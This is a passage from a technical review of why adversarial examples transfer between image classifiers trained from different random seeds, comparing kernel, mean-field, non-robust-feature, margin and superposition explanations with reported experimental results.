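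Li and colleagues compared the final kernels of networks whose starting weights were drawn from a normal, truncated normal or uniform distribution. The networks had similar accuracy and their kernels followed similar patterns of change, but they did not converge to the same final kernel. Because no two of the networks shared a distribution, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the distribution and how much from ordinary variation between runs with different seeds.

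In the same study, Li and colleagues also found that networks with ordinary training and several kinds of adversarial training had nearly the same kernel before the learning rate fell. Large differences appeared only afterwards. The early similarity would suggest that the kernel's early development varies little between seeds if the networks started from different weights, but it would be much weaker evidence of this if they shared starting weights.

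In Loo and colleagues' three runs of ordinary training, the final kernels were evidently about equally good for classifying ordinary images but differed much more in how they responded to attacks. Classifiers built on these kernels had a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points in accuracy on ordinary images and 9.75 points under PGD. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation.

Another of their experiments shows that a small change in the kernel does not guarantee similar robustness, so kernel distance alone could not settle the question. They trained a ResNet18 adversarially for ten passes through the data, subtracted its output, and continued training on ordinary images. Accuracy under PGD was 62.1% when they kept the kernel fixed, but 45.0% when they let it change by training the network itself at a very low learning rate, although the kernel moved a distance of only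 0.014. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 82% in both cases. The kernel's movement may not be the only cause of the difference in robustness.

### Very wide networks can learn features and still agree

The best defence of a wide-network explanation drops the fixed kernel and keeps the idea that random differences average out. In the two-layer network used earlier, replace the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ in front of the sum with $1/n$:

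$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} a_r \max(w_r\cdot x,\,0).$$

The output is now an average over the $n$ hidden units, so the weight vectors must move a distance that does not shrink with width. The network therefore learns features even at infinite width. Researchers call this the mean-field limit.

The starting function vanishes in this limit because the signs $a_r$ are random. Each unit contributes a random term with mean zero, and the average of $n$ of these terms is typically proportional in size to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the earlier example with standard normal starting weights, the new scaling reduces the standard deviation of the starting output from 0.71 to 0.007 for 10,000 units.

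Each unit's influence on the output is of order $1/n$, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to $n$ for the units to keep moving. With squared loss, unit $r$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_r}{dt} = -\lambda\sum_i \big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big)\,a_r\,\mathbf{1}[w_r\cdot x_i>0]\;x_i,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[w_r\cdot x_i>0]$ is 1 if the unit is active on image $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The other units affect unit $r$ only through the function $f_t$, and $f_t$ is an average over all of them. With infinitely many units, that average depends only on the distribution from which the starting weights come, not on the particular weights drawn.

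Every seed therefore begins with the same function, zero, and the same distribution of units. The function determines how each unit moves, and the new distribution of units determines the next function. By induction over small steps, all seeds compute the same function at every later time. They also have the same input gradient,

$$\nabla_x f_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[a\,\mathbf{1}[w_t\cdot x>0]\,w_t\big],$$

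where the average runs over the distribution of units at time $t$. The kernel changes as the units move, but it changes in the same way for every seed.

In *Feature learning in infinite-width neural networks* (2020), Yang and Hu extended this kind of limit to deeper networks using maximal-update scaling, a choice of starting weights and learning rates that lets the internal values of every layer change by an amount that does not shrink with width. The output layer's starting weights are small enough that its sum again behaves like an average of terms with random signs, so the starting function approaches zero as the network widens.

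This theory avoids two weaknesses of the fixed-kernel explanation. It doesn't require subtracting the starting function, and it allows the large kernel changes that ordinary training produces. It predicts that the attack would transfer, but it gives no simple formula for the shared gradient. To find that gradient, and so the perturbation, an attacker would have to follow the whole course of training, for example by training a wide network of their own.

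### How wide a network must be

The starting function's input gradient shrinks at the same rate as its output but starts much larger when images have many pixels. In the 3,072-value example from the last section, the seed-specific part had length 39.2 with standard normal starting weights. Under the new scaling, its length is about $39.2/\sqrt{n}$. The table assumes that the shared part still has length 1.48, as in that example, and ignores other differences between seeds.

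| Hidden units | Length of the seed-specific part | Cosine between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

In this example, the cosine was 0.001 at any width under the old scaling. With the new scaling, the cosine between two seeds is high once the network has several times as many hidden units as the image has values. These numbers are for a two-layer network with a very simple training set, so they are not a forecast for a ResNet18.

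The other differences between seeds could be larger in practice. The argument for the limit fixes the training time and then lets the width $n$ grow, but small differences between two finite networks may grow as training continues. If these differences doubled ten times, they would become about 1,000 times larger. Because they shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the networks would need about a million times as many units to compensate.

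Early training amplifies differences in real networks. Kwok and colleagues found this for the weights, and Fort and colleagues found that copies separated very early also disagreed about more test labels than copies separated later. Neither result measures input gradients.

The infinite-width limit alone cannot account for the transfer between the LeNets described earlier, because the cosine between their gradients is 0.21. This doesn't refute the theory, since those networks may be too narrow for the limit to describe them.

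Varying the width would distinguish between the two theories. If ordinary networks keep their starting functions and stay in the kernel regime, widening them should leave the gradient cosine between seeds roughly unchanged. If they approach a feature-learning limit, the cosine should rise towards 1, and even perturbations that barely fool the source should begin to transfer. The gradient cosine would be a clearer test than the transfer rate, which also depends on the target's robustness.

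## Can the training data explain transfer without a kernel?

The training data can lead two networks to share adversarial examples even if neither behaves like a fixed kernel method. The networks may learn the same fragile patterns, reach solutions that the same perturbation fools, or pack the same related concepts into too few dimensions. Only the work on shared fragile patterns reports transfer rates between ordinary image classifiers trained from different seeds, and its experiments also show that each network has weaknesses of its own.

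### Useful patterns that a tiny change can reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes transfer to non-robust features. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up similar patterns, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool both networks.

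For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ or $-1$, they define a feature as any function $\phi$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,\phi(x)\right] \ge \rho,$$

and robust if, for some $\gamma > 0$, it also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\eta}\; y\,\phi(x+\eta)\right] \ge \gamma,$$

where the minimum covers every perturbation within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition even for $\gamma = 0$. Unlike the eigenvector features described earlier, these features do not depend on a kernel.

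Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which the images of each class follow a normal distribution. If the features vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose a robust pattern averages +1 or −1, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 1, and a fragile pattern averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the robust pattern is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only the fragile pattern is right 98% of the time. The best classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40 and is right 99% of the time. Its input gradient points almost exactly along the fragile pattern, and shifting that pattern by 0.2 toward the wrong class cuts accuracy to 9%. A classifier that gave the fragile pattern a weight of 10 would have nearly the same gradient direction, with a cosine of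 0.997 between the two.

With many fragile patterns, the gradients could differ much more. If there were 100 equally steep patterns and each network learned a random half of them, the cosine between two networks' gradients would be about 0.5. If each learned a random fifth, it would be about 0.2, close to the 0.21 measured for the LeNets. The hypothesis therefore fits almost any degree of similarity unless it also predicts which patterns a network will learn.

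### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and chose a new label for every training image. They altered each image with 100 steps of PGD, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, so that the network would predict the new label. They then trained another network on the altered images with their new labels and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

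The altered images look unchanged to a person, and their labels look wrong. In one version of the experiment, the new labels were random, and in the other, each class received the label of the next class in the list. Both versions were repeated on photographs from nine groups of animals in ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary animal photographs |
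|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is stronger evidence, because the visible content of each training image consistently points to a wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible content would give every cat the next class's label. The new network made this kind of error on 16.2% of the test images and gave the correct label for 43.7%, so it relied more on the perturbations.

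The result depends on which network the perturbations come from. When Ilyas and colleagues computed them on an adversarially trained network, a network trained on the next-class version gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the next class's label for 65.5%. Adversarial training had evidently removed most of the patterns that made the perturbations informative.

They also built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 48.2% under attacks of $\ell_2$ length 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Changing only the training images therefore made a network much more robust. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a later reply to comments, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) avoided claiming that the dataset is the only cause of adversarial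 examples, since some architectures might be unable to learn a given non-robust feature.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a problem with the random labels. A perturbation towards "dog" may slightly strengthen a robust dog feature as well as fragile ones. Random labels make the rest of the image uninformative, so a network could learn from that faint robust signal. Goh found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The next-class labels avoid this problem because the robust features in the original image point strongly to the wrong label, and a small perturbation cannot reverse them.

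Another objection, from Eric Wallace, is that the new network may just be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but reply that a copy can only be accurate on new images if the features it copies are useful for classifying those images.

### Kernel theory also predicts learning from perturbations

A short calculation shows that the mislabelling experiment cannot decide between the data explanation and the kernel explanation. Take a task with two labels, a fixed kernel $\Theta$ and a starting function of zero. Let $f$ be the old network's function, and let $\tilde{x}_i$ be an altered image with new label $t_i = \pm 1$. Under squared loss, the first training step on the altered images gives the new network a function proportional to

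$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_i t_i\, \Theta(x, \tilde{x}_i).$$

With a fixed kernel, the overlap between two functions is the inner product of the weight changes that produce them. Here it equals

$$\langle f_{\text{new}}, f\rangle = \sum_i t_i\, f(\tilde{x}_i).$$

Every term is positive, because the attack made the old network predict $t_i$ for $\tilde{x}_i$. The new network therefore starts by moving towards the old network's function, even if every new label is wrong. Very wide networks with different seeds have the same kernel, so the argument also applies to them.

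A positive overlap doesn't guarantee high accuracy, and the calculation fails if the kernel changes during training or differs between the networks. The kernels of ordinary ResNets do change during training, yet these networks still learn from perturbations, so some form of the effect must exist outside the kernel regime.

### Does learning from perturbations predict transfer?

If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, attacks should transfer best to the architectures that learn those features most easily. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. The higher an architecture's accuracy on ordinary test images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. The same pattern appeared when they counted only attacks that produced the attacker's chosen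 label.

The test covers only five architectures and provides little evidence about transfer between networks of the same architecture trained from different seeds. Two such networks should learn about equally well from any training set, so the relationship across architectures cannot explain why some attacks transfer between them and others don't.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, supplies the missing comparison by holding the architecture fixed and changing the attack. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, $f$, on CIFAR-10, along with ten more from fresh random starting weights, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$. The attack pushes $f$ towards a chosen wrong label $y'$ while keeping the other ten on the correct label $y$:

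$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t - \alpha\left[\nabla_x L(f, x^t, y') + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i, x^t, y)\right]\right).$$

Nakkiran then tested the resulting example on a new ResNet18 that was not used in the attack, and counted a success only if the network predicted $y'$. The last column shows the results of repeating the mislabelling experiment with each kind of attack and next-class labels.

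| Attack | Success on the source | Success on a new network | Accuracy after training on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Non-transferring attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Non-transferring attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The PGD rows are useful evidence by themselves because they show targeted transfer between networks with different starting weights. The 52.1% is well below the 90% that Ravikumar and colleagues found for untargeted attacks with the same budget, as expected, since targeted attacks have a stricter criterion for success.

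The other rows show that a network has some adversarial examples that fool only that network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs, meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. They could not exist if the networks computed exactly the same function, as kernel theory predicts at infinite width.

However, a small difference between networks might be enough to produce adversarial examples that don't transfer. Ravikumar and colleagues could fool their ResNet18s with perturbations of average $\ell_2$ length 0.178, a fourteenth of Nakkiran's budget of 2.5. If Nakkiran's networks were equally fragile and nearly linear, an attack could succeed using only the seed-specific part of the gradient, even if that part had just 7% of the gradient's length. The gradients of two such networks would have a cosine similarity of about 0.995. Targeted attacks need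 longer perturbations, so the seed-specific part would have to be somewhat larger. But networks with very similar gradients could still have a transfer rate near zero if the attacker deliberately avoided the part of the gradient they share.

### What the non-transferring attacks imply

Nakkiran concludes that adversarial examples can be features or bugs, depending on how the attacker finds them. A network trained on adversarial examples that don't transfer labeled more than 70% of ordinary test images as the class after the correct one, so it had learned the images' visible content rather than the perturbations.

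Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never denied that bugs exist. They see Nakkiran's result as support for their view of transfer, because a new network also learns nothing useful from attacks that don't transfer. When they added the result to their comparison of learning and transfer across architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

Their reply gives convincing evidence that the learnable patterns lie in the shared part of the gradient, since removing what the networks share also removed what a new network could learn. It doesn't show that everything in the shared part is learnable, because Nakkiran's attack suppresses any direction that other seeds respond to, whether or not that direction helps to classify new images.

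The network's preference for perturbations over visible content is also less stable than the original experiment suggested. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD and a budget of 8/255, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of test images and the next class's label for 40.4%. With the $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, it gave the correct label slightly more often than the next class's, 33.2% to 27.3%.

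Nakkiran also argues that the definition of a non-robust feature excludes nothing, because for every robust feature there is some fragile function that agrees with it on all the data. To show that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no intrinsically fragile pattern, Nakkiran built a dataset of all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But a ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

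This dataset could distinguish between the two explanations of transfer. Suppose we train two networks with different seeds on the same black and white images with the same wrong labels. Kernel theory without a starting function predicts that their adversarial examples should transfer, as it does for the noisy training points that Hou and colleagues studied. If transfer requires useful features, the examples should not transfer, because the wrong labels contain no pattern that helps on new images.

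### A perturbation built from the training data

For linear classifiers, a shared adversarial direction exists whether or not the data contain useful patterns. Let the classifier's output be $w \cdot x$, and define

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i$$

for $N$ training inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. With equal numbers of each label, $v$ is half the difference between the class means. The product $w \cdot v$ is the average of $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$, which is the classifier's average margin on the training data. Moving an input by $v$ against its label therefore lowers its margin by exactly that average. This fools the classifier on every input whose margin is below average, whatever its weights are.

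*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2019) studies shared directions of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues say the theoretical work in this area covers only simple models or perturbations of unbounded size.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks of any width and with bounded perturbations. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended it from training inputs to new ones. Both results concern networks trained with logistic or exponential loss, which keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the weights never stop growing. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show where this leads. If training with very small steps fits every label, the weights converge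 in direction to a solution of the first-order conditions for

$$\min_{w}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

This is a problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training input a margin of at least 1. The first-order conditions force each hidden unit's weight vector to be a weighted sum of training inputs:

$$w_r = a_r \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ir}\, x_i.$$

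Here $a_r$ is the unit's output weight, $s_{ir}$ is 1 if the unit is active on $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_i$ is zero unless the margin at $x_i$ is exactly 1. The starting weights don't appear because they become negligible as the trained weights grow, unlike in the kernel regime, where the weights stay close to their starting values.

If the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, each $y_i x_i$ has a positive inner product with $u = \sum_j y_j x_j$, because its large inner product with itself outweighs the small ones with the other terms. Every unit with a positive output weight therefore has $w_r \cdot u \geq 0$, and every unit with a negative one has $w_r \cdot u \leq 0$. Moving against $u$ reduces the input to the units that push the output toward +1 and increases the input to those that push it toward −1. Networks trained from different seeds can share this weakness even if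 they distribute the training examples differently among their units.

The table compares the two theorems for inputs with $d$ values. In the last row, $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different training inputs or two different cluster centres, and $s = 4\sigma\sqrt{d}\ln d$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each value around its cluster's centre.

| | Vardi and colleagues | Frei and colleagues |
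|---|---|---|
| Training data | $N$ inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$, nearly perpendicular | $k$ clusters with centres $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt{d}$, nearly perpendicular |
| Direction | $\sum_i y_i x_i$ | $\sum_j y_j \mu_j$ |
| Length needed | order $\sqrt{d/N}$ | order $\sqrt{d/k}$ |
| Where it works | every training input | almost every new input |
| Main condition | $N \le (d+1)/(3p+3)$ | $k(p+s+1) \le (d-s+1)/10$ |

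Both theorems also assume a substantial share of each label, and Frei and colleagues assume at least $k \ln^2 d$ training inputs so that every cluster appears among them.

An example adapted from Vardi and colleagues shows how small the perturbation can be. It uses 3,072 perpendicular inputs of length 55, each with 3,072 values, and half of the inputs are labelled +1. A network with no bias terms can fit all the labels using one unit per input, with each unit's weight vector pointing at its own input. A perturbation of length 2 along $u$ reaches this network's decision boundary from any of the inputs. If each unit instead had a doubled weight vector and a negative bias, so that it switched on only near its own input, reaching the boundary would take a perturbation of length about 28. But this more robust network has larger weights, and training favours smaller ones.

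### How far the margin argument reaches

The conditions on the data are strict, and photographs of cats vary far more than they allow. For inputs with 3,072 values, where a typical value at a cluster's centre is about 1 in size, the condition of Frei and colleagues requires $\sigma$ to be below about 0.08, even for two clusters with exactly perpendicular centres.

Experiments suggest that the conclusion holds more widely. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random inputs with random labels, using five seeds for each setting. They varied the number of inputs from $\sqrt{d}$ to $d^{1.5}$, although the theorem covers only about $\sqrt{d}$. In every setting, a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ changed the predicted label of every input whose margin was close to the smallest. These inputs made up at least 92% of the training data. The required length varied little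 between seeds or across network widths from 100 to 8,000.

Because the labels were random, no pattern in the data could predict the label of a new point, yet the training set still determined a direction that fooled the networks. With $\sqrt{d}$ inputs, all the margins were close to the smallest one, so the direction was identical for all five seeds. At least for attacks on training inputs, shared adversarial directions therefore don't have to help predict labels, as non-robust features do.

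The theorems prove that a shared perturbation exists, but not that an attack on one network will find it. PGD on the source network could follow a steeper direction specific to that network, as Nakkiran's attacks are designed to do. Testing $u$ and a PGD perturbation from one seed on a network trained from another seed would show how much of ordinary transfer $u$ accounts for.

Training time is a more serious limitation. Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, raising the learning rate as they went. With exponential loss, reaching $10^{-30}$ requires outputs about ten times as large as reaching 0.001. The output of these networks grows with the square of the weights, so the weights would be only about three times as large. The influence of the starting weights therefore fades slowly, and an ordinary training run may end while they still affect the gradient.

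If margins govern the outcome, two networks trained from different seeds with logistic loss should eventually become vulnerable to the same perturbation, whatever their width or the scale of their starting weights. Kernel theory does not predict this. In the kernel regime with squared loss, two networks with large starting weights keep very different gradients however long they train. Measuring transfer at several points during a long training run would test the margin prediction.

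### More concepts than dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) look for the cause inside the network. A layer is in superposition when it represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions for different concepts can't all be perpendicular, so activating one concept partly activates others. On ordinary inputs, few concepts are active at once, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can combine many small interferences.

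The main test uses an artificial task. The input $x$ has one block of numbers for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the input to $m < k$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and computes the score of class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$. Because the correct class can be calculated from the input, one can check whether a perturbation has changed the correct class.

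To move an input from class $j$ to class $t$, an attacker must raise $(w_t - w_j)\cdot h$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes $h$ by $W_e\eta$, so it raises this difference by

$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot W_e\,\eta = \eta \cdot W_e^\top (w_t - w_j).$$

For a fixed $\ell_2$ length, the product is largest when the two vectors are parallel, so the best perturbation is

$$\eta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_j).$$

In the trained networks, the columns of $W_e$ for class $c$ point in nearly the same direction as $w_c$, so the change to the inputs of class $i$ is proportional to $w_i \cdot (w_t - w_j)$, the overlap between that class's direction and the direction of the attack.

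Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with one input number per class, and $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$. If $w_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the inputs in the proportions (−1, 1, 0). If $w_3 = (0.71, −0.71)$, the proportions are (−1, 1, −1.41). Lowering the third input helps the attack in this second network, even though that input should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2. The cosine similarity between the two attacks is 0.71, so networks that use the same number of dimensions can have different adversarial examples.

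PGD perturbations closely matched the formula, with average cosines of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. This is weaker support than it seems, because the network is linear and $W_e^\top (w_t - w_j)$ is the input gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows a closely related gradient, so it should find nearly the same direction. Attacks that don't use gradients are a better check, and for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, two of them had cosines of 0.79 and 0.55 with the formula.

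### When two seeds arrange their concepts alike

Stevinson and colleagues prove that two networks whose internal directions differ only by a rotation have identical best perturbations of the input, because the formula for the best attack depends only on inner products, which rotation preserves. This fits the contrast that Gupta and colleagues found between attacks on images and attacks on internal layers.

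Whether two networks with different seeds arrange their concepts alike depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks, differing only in their seed, on each of three kinds of input. In the first, the inputs varied independently. In the second, the classes formed pairs that tended to be active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours tended to be active together. Networks reduce interference by separating the directions of concepts that often occur together, so stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements.

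The table gives the transfer rates over 45 pairs of seeds and, for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the similarity of the networks' internal arrangements. Each network has a list of cosines between its class directions, and the similarity of two networks is the correlation between their lists.

| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangements | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
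| Ring of classes | 0.92 | 98% |

All three kinds of network were accurate, so accuracy and a common architecture are evidently not enough for attacks to transfer. Kernel theory does not predict that transfer depends on correlations in the inputs, because its argument for a shared gradient holds with or without them.

Stevinson and colleagues also removed the superposition by giving the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, and then found no successful adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When the layer had two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

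### Superposition in image classifiers

To look for the same mechanism in photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score, leaving out the original and target classes, and correlated these changes with the overlaps $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_j)$. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

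Part of this pattern follows from how the scores are computed. A perturbation that shifts the layer's output by $\Delta h$ changes each score by $w_c \cdot \Delta h$, so the test measures how closely $\Delta h$ lines up with $w_t - w_j$. In two dimensions, an attack has few ways to cross the boundary without this alignment.

The comparison across seeds is more informative about transfer. On CIFAR-10, five networks trained from different seeds had very similar overlaps between their class directions, with a correlation of 0.99 for two dimensions and 0.80 for ten. Related classes, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together in each network. But these figures describe only the final layer. Two networks could agree there while their earlier layers respond to different changes in the pixels.

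Robustness on photographs hardly depended on the amount of superposition. Accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255 was 11.5% with a two-dimensional layer and 13.8% with a ten-dimensional one, although accuracy on ordinary images rose from 58% to 89%. If interference between classes were the main cause of adversarial examples, the wider layer should have helped much more. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a sufficient but not a necessary cause. Tsilivis and Kempe's results support this, since attacks reduced their networks' accuracy to zero even though the networks had at least 1,000 hidden units and the task had only two classes. Those networks could still have superposition among concepts other than the classes.

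The similarity between seeds can also disappear. Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer that had been pretrained on millions of other photographs. The resulting networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their class directions were about evenly spaced but in a different order for each seed. The researchers suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange the classes alike because they confuse the same pairs of classes. If the final layer determines how well attacks transfer, they should transfer less often between the fine-tuned networks than between networks trained only on CIFAR-10. A fair test would pretrain each network separately, so that they don't start from the same early layers.
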